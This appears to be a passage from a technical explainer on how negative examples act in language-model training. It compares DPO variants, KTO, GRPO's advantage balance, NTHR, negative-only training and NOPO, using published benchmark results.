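DPO's summaries got much worse with further training, while SquaredPO's stayed about as good as the starting model's. SquaredPO may have been stable partly because it taught the policy little, and the team hadn't tuned SquaredPO's settings. The experiment doesn't show that displacement caused DPO's decline, since four passes with such a weak penalty could harm a policy in other ways.

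Simpler remedies include DPO+NLL, which raises the chosen response's probability directly by adding an imitation loss on that response. With common settings (β = 0.1 and a weight of 1 on the imitation loss), this loss pushes the probability up at least ten times as strongly as DPO does, so training becomes mostly imitation. Bounded-DPO, from Cho and colleagues, instead limits what the policy can gain from the rejected response. It replaces that response's probability in the loss with a mixture of its current and starting probabilities. Pushing the rejected response's probability towards zero then widens the gap between the two responses only up to a limit, and any further gain has to come from raising the chosen response's probability.

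### KTO's separate weights

KTO, which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no pairs. Each example is one response labelled desirable or undesirable. Let u be the log of the response's current probability divided by its reference probability, and let z be an estimate of the policy's average KL divergence from the reference model, which training treats as a constant. The losses are

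$$L_{\text{desirable}} = \lambda_D\,[1 - \sigma(\beta(u - z))], \qquad L_{\text{undesirable}} = \lambda_U\,[1 - \sigma(\beta(z - u))]$$

The developer chooses two weights, λ_D for desirable responses and λ_U for undesirable ones. If a dataset has 1,000 thumbs up and 4,000 thumbs down, setting λ_D to 4 and λ_U to 1 gives both classes the same total weight. With equal weights, the undesirable responses would contribute four times as much as the desirable ones at the start of training.

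KTO's gradient with respect to a response's log-probability also shrinks as u moves away from z in either direction. With β = 0.1 and z = 0, it is about 38 times smaller for an undesirable response whose log-probability has fallen by 50 than for one at its starting probability. KTO therefore limits excessive suppression without a separate gate. But it also has little effect on desirable responses that have become very unlikely, which may be the ones the policy most needs to learn. The two weights scale the gradient for each class, but they don't control which responses gain the probability that undesirable ones lose.

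### GRPO's balance within a group

With rewards of 1 and 0 and a fraction p of correct responses, GRPO's normalisation gives each correct response an advantage of (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)) and each incorrect one −p/√(p(1 − p)). For groups of eight, this gives:

| Correct responses | Each correct one | Each incorrect one | Total in each direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
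| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 3.46 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 |

In GRPO, if a prompt has six correct responses and two incorrect ones, each incorrect response gets three times the weight of each correct one, but the two groups have equal total weight. On hard prompts, where few responses are correct, each correct response gets the larger weight, so GRPO has no general bias towards incorrect responses. The totals can become unequal when incorrect responses are longer, because many versions of GRPO apply a response's advantage to each of its tokens and weight all tokens equally. If each incorrect response in the example is twice as long as each correct one, the total downward push is twice the upward push.

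Even when the totals balance, training can push the policy away from sound reasoning. Suppose both incorrect responses to "What is 17 × 24?" split 24 into 20 and 4 and then make a mistake, while only two of the six correct responses use that method. The net push on the words that introduce the split is 2 × 0.58 − 2 × 1.73 = −2.31, so the policy becomes less likely to use the method even though it is sound.

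Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured such interference in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. They sampled eight responses to each maths question and kept the questions that had both correct and incorrect ones. For each question, they made one GRPO update to a fresh copy of the policy and measured how much the log-probability of the correct responses changed. On many questions it barely rose, and on some it fell. When they removed the downward pushes on incorrect responses, the gains were often several times larger. The questions with the smallest gains tended to have incorrect responses that were nearly correct. In one such response, to a question about how many odd primes are below 30, the policy correctly picked out the primes from its list of odd numbers, but the list stopped at 27, so it missed 29 and answered 8 instead of 9. GRPO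 penalises the whole response, including the correctly identified primes.

Removing the terms that lower the probability of incorrect responses altogether didn't improve accuracy, however. After full training, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 41.1% on five maths benchmarks with ordinary GRPO and 39.8% without those terms. So a method that raises the probability of correct responses more in one update doesn't necessarily produce a better policy after full training.

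Deng and colleagues therefore weaken the penalty only on certain tokens. Their method, NTHR, uses the similarity of the network's internal states and prediction errors to find the tokens in incorrect responses whose penalty would most reduce the probability of the correct responses. These are often words from valid steps, such as "prime" and "intersection" in the example. NTHR raised average accuracy over GRPO in all five comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.4 points, but the evidence is weaker than this consistency suggests because some benchmarks are very small. The 3-billion-parameter model had the largest average gain. Its accuracy rose from 35.0% to 47.5% on AMC, apparently a set of only 40 problems. This increase alone adds 2.5 points to the average, more than the whole gain, and accuracy fell on two of the other benchmarks.

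### Training on incorrect responses alone

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen models with 7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 7,500 maths problems, sampling eight responses to each problem. One version of each model learned only from correct responses and another only from incorrect ones. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@k for larger k is the accuracy that best-of-k would have with a perfect judge.

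Training only on incorrect responses improved the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 about as much as GRPO did, and gave better results than GRPO at 256 attempts. Training only on correct responses also improved pass@1, but beyond eight attempts the policy did worse than before training because it kept producing the same few solutions. The 4-billion-parameter model didn't improve when trained only on correct responses. Training it only on incorrect ones brought pass@1 on the MATH test set to 94.0% and pass@64 to 98.0%, almost the same as GRPO's 93.9% and 98.2%.

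The softmax also explains this effect. Suppose a policy gives a wrong token a probability of 60%, the right one 25% and a third one 15%. One update against the wrong token, with the same step size as before, changes these to 45%, 36% and 19%. The right token becomes more likely even though training never raised it directly. In the earlier example, the same kind of update made the chosen output less likely because the rejected output was already rare and the policy strongly favoured a third output.

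This helps to reconcile the findings on DPO with those on reinforcement learning. DPO usually trains on a fixed dataset, so the same rejected response returns in every pass, however unlikely it has become. In reinforcement learning, the policy trains on responses it samples itself, so it rarely produces, or gets a penalty for, a response that has become very unlikely. When it does make a mistake, the wrong step usually had a substantial probability, which can shift to plausible alternatives. That helps only if one of the alternatives is right, and a policy without the relevant knowledge might replace one wrong answer with another. Zhu, Xia and colleagues describe the effect as refining what the policy already knows. Their 4-billion-parameter model, for example, already scored 94.5% on the same test in its separate thinking mode.

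Their results also qualify those of Deng and colleagues by showing that some of the effect of penalizing incorrect responses is useful. Without these penalties, the sampled correct responses quickly become more likely, but the policy loses other correct solutions that it didn't sample. The harm comes from penalizing valid steps within a wrong response. A method that works on single tokens can reduce that penalty without discarding the response.

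Nearly correct responses may be both the most informative negatives and the most disruptive. In *How Much Do LLMs Learn from Negative Examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) trained one version of a model on correct answers to multiple-choice questions and another on incorrect ones, then picked the answer that was most likely under the first relative to the second. In one phase of training, near misses improved accuracy roughly ten times as much per example as correct answers did. This is consistent with the evidence that near misses hold back correct responses under GRPO. With two separate versions, learning the wrong answers can't lower the first version's probability of the right ones, whereas a policy under GRPO has to learn from both with the same weights. The policy may therefore use the information in near misses less efficiently.

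### When only the rejections are reliable

Learning from incorrect responses is especially attractive when a verifier can recognise failure but not success. For example, a program that fails a test is wrong, but passing two tests doesn't mean it will pass a third. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) studied three such verifiers: the few public tests supplied with programming problems, a check that answers to logic puzzles have the right format and allowed values, and a language model that looks for errors in its own policy's maths solutions. The table gives the ranges across benchmarks and two policies, Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

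| Verifier | Rejected responses that are wrong | Accepted responses that are wrong | Wrong responses it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tests | 100% | 20–67% | 82–91% |
| Puzzle format check | 100% | 73–78% | 35–56% |
| Language model | 96–97% | 44–46% | 9–13% |

GRPO would reward every accepted response, including the many that are wrong. Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO) trains only on the rejected ones. Its loss pushes down each rejected response's log-probability with a strength proportional to 2σ(βΔ), where Δ is the change in that log-probability since training began. With β = 0.1, the strength falls to about a quarter of its initial value once the log-probability has dropped by 20, so NOPO, like Gate-DPO, pushes less on responses that are already unlikely.

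NOPO then multiplies the push against each rejected response by the share of the group that the verifier accepted. If 4 of 16 responses pass, each of the other 12 gets a quarter of the full weight. If none pass, NOPO skips the group, because nothing suggests that the policy has a better response to move towards. Accepted responses therefore affect training only through their number. Removing this weighting lowered the 8-billion-parameter policy's average pass@16 from 52.1% to 49.4%.

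With the weighting, NOPO had the best average pass@16 on both policies. For the smaller one it was 52.9%, compared with 48.9% for GRPO and 46.9% before training. The results depend heavily on the number of attempts, as the smaller policy's accuracy on the programming benchmark CodeContests shows:

| Attempts | Starting policy | GRPO | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 37.2% | 26.9% |
| 4 | 33.5% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
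| 16 | 41.2% | 43.8% | 50.5% |
| 512 | 51.1% | 48.5% | 67.0% |

GRPO is far better for a user who wants one answer, even though about a fifth of the programs that the verifier accepted before training were wrong. On LiveCodeBench, another programming benchmark, NOPO's single-attempt accuracy was slightly below the starting policy's. NOPO has a large advantage at 512 attempts, but using it requires a judge that can find the right program among them, and NOPO is meant for settings without such a judge.

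There is some evidence that NOPO avoids rewarding false positives. Training with it on CodeContests lowered the share of accepted programs that were wrong from 20.7% to 16.6%, while GRPO raised the share. But this may not be the main reason NOPO does better than GRPO, because its lead in pass@16 was no larger on benchmarks where more of the accepted responses were wrong. Zhu, Xia and colleagues also found that when the verifier is reliable, training on incorrect responses alone improves results when the model is allowed many attempts. A comparison on the same problems with a complete set of tests would show how much of NOPO's gain comes from ignoring false positives and how much from preserving variety.

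The main results come from training and testing on the same problems, although training used only the partial verifiers. The gains carried over to new problems. After training on CodeContests, average pass@16 on three other programming benchmarks was 29.5%, compared with 23.3% for GRPO and 23.7% for the starting policy. Training mostly on negatives can become unstable, with the policy's outputs becoming more random, so Xu and colleagues used the last checkpoint saved before that happened.

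NOPO also needs a verifier that catches a reasonable share of mistakes. On olympiad mathematics, where the language-model verifier flagged only about one wrong solution in ten, NOPO beat GRPO by 0.9 points with the smaller policy but scored 0.5 points lower with the larger one. A developer can check both conditions by labelling a few hundred responses. Nearly all the responses the verifier rejects should be wrong, and it should reject a substantial share of the wrong ones.
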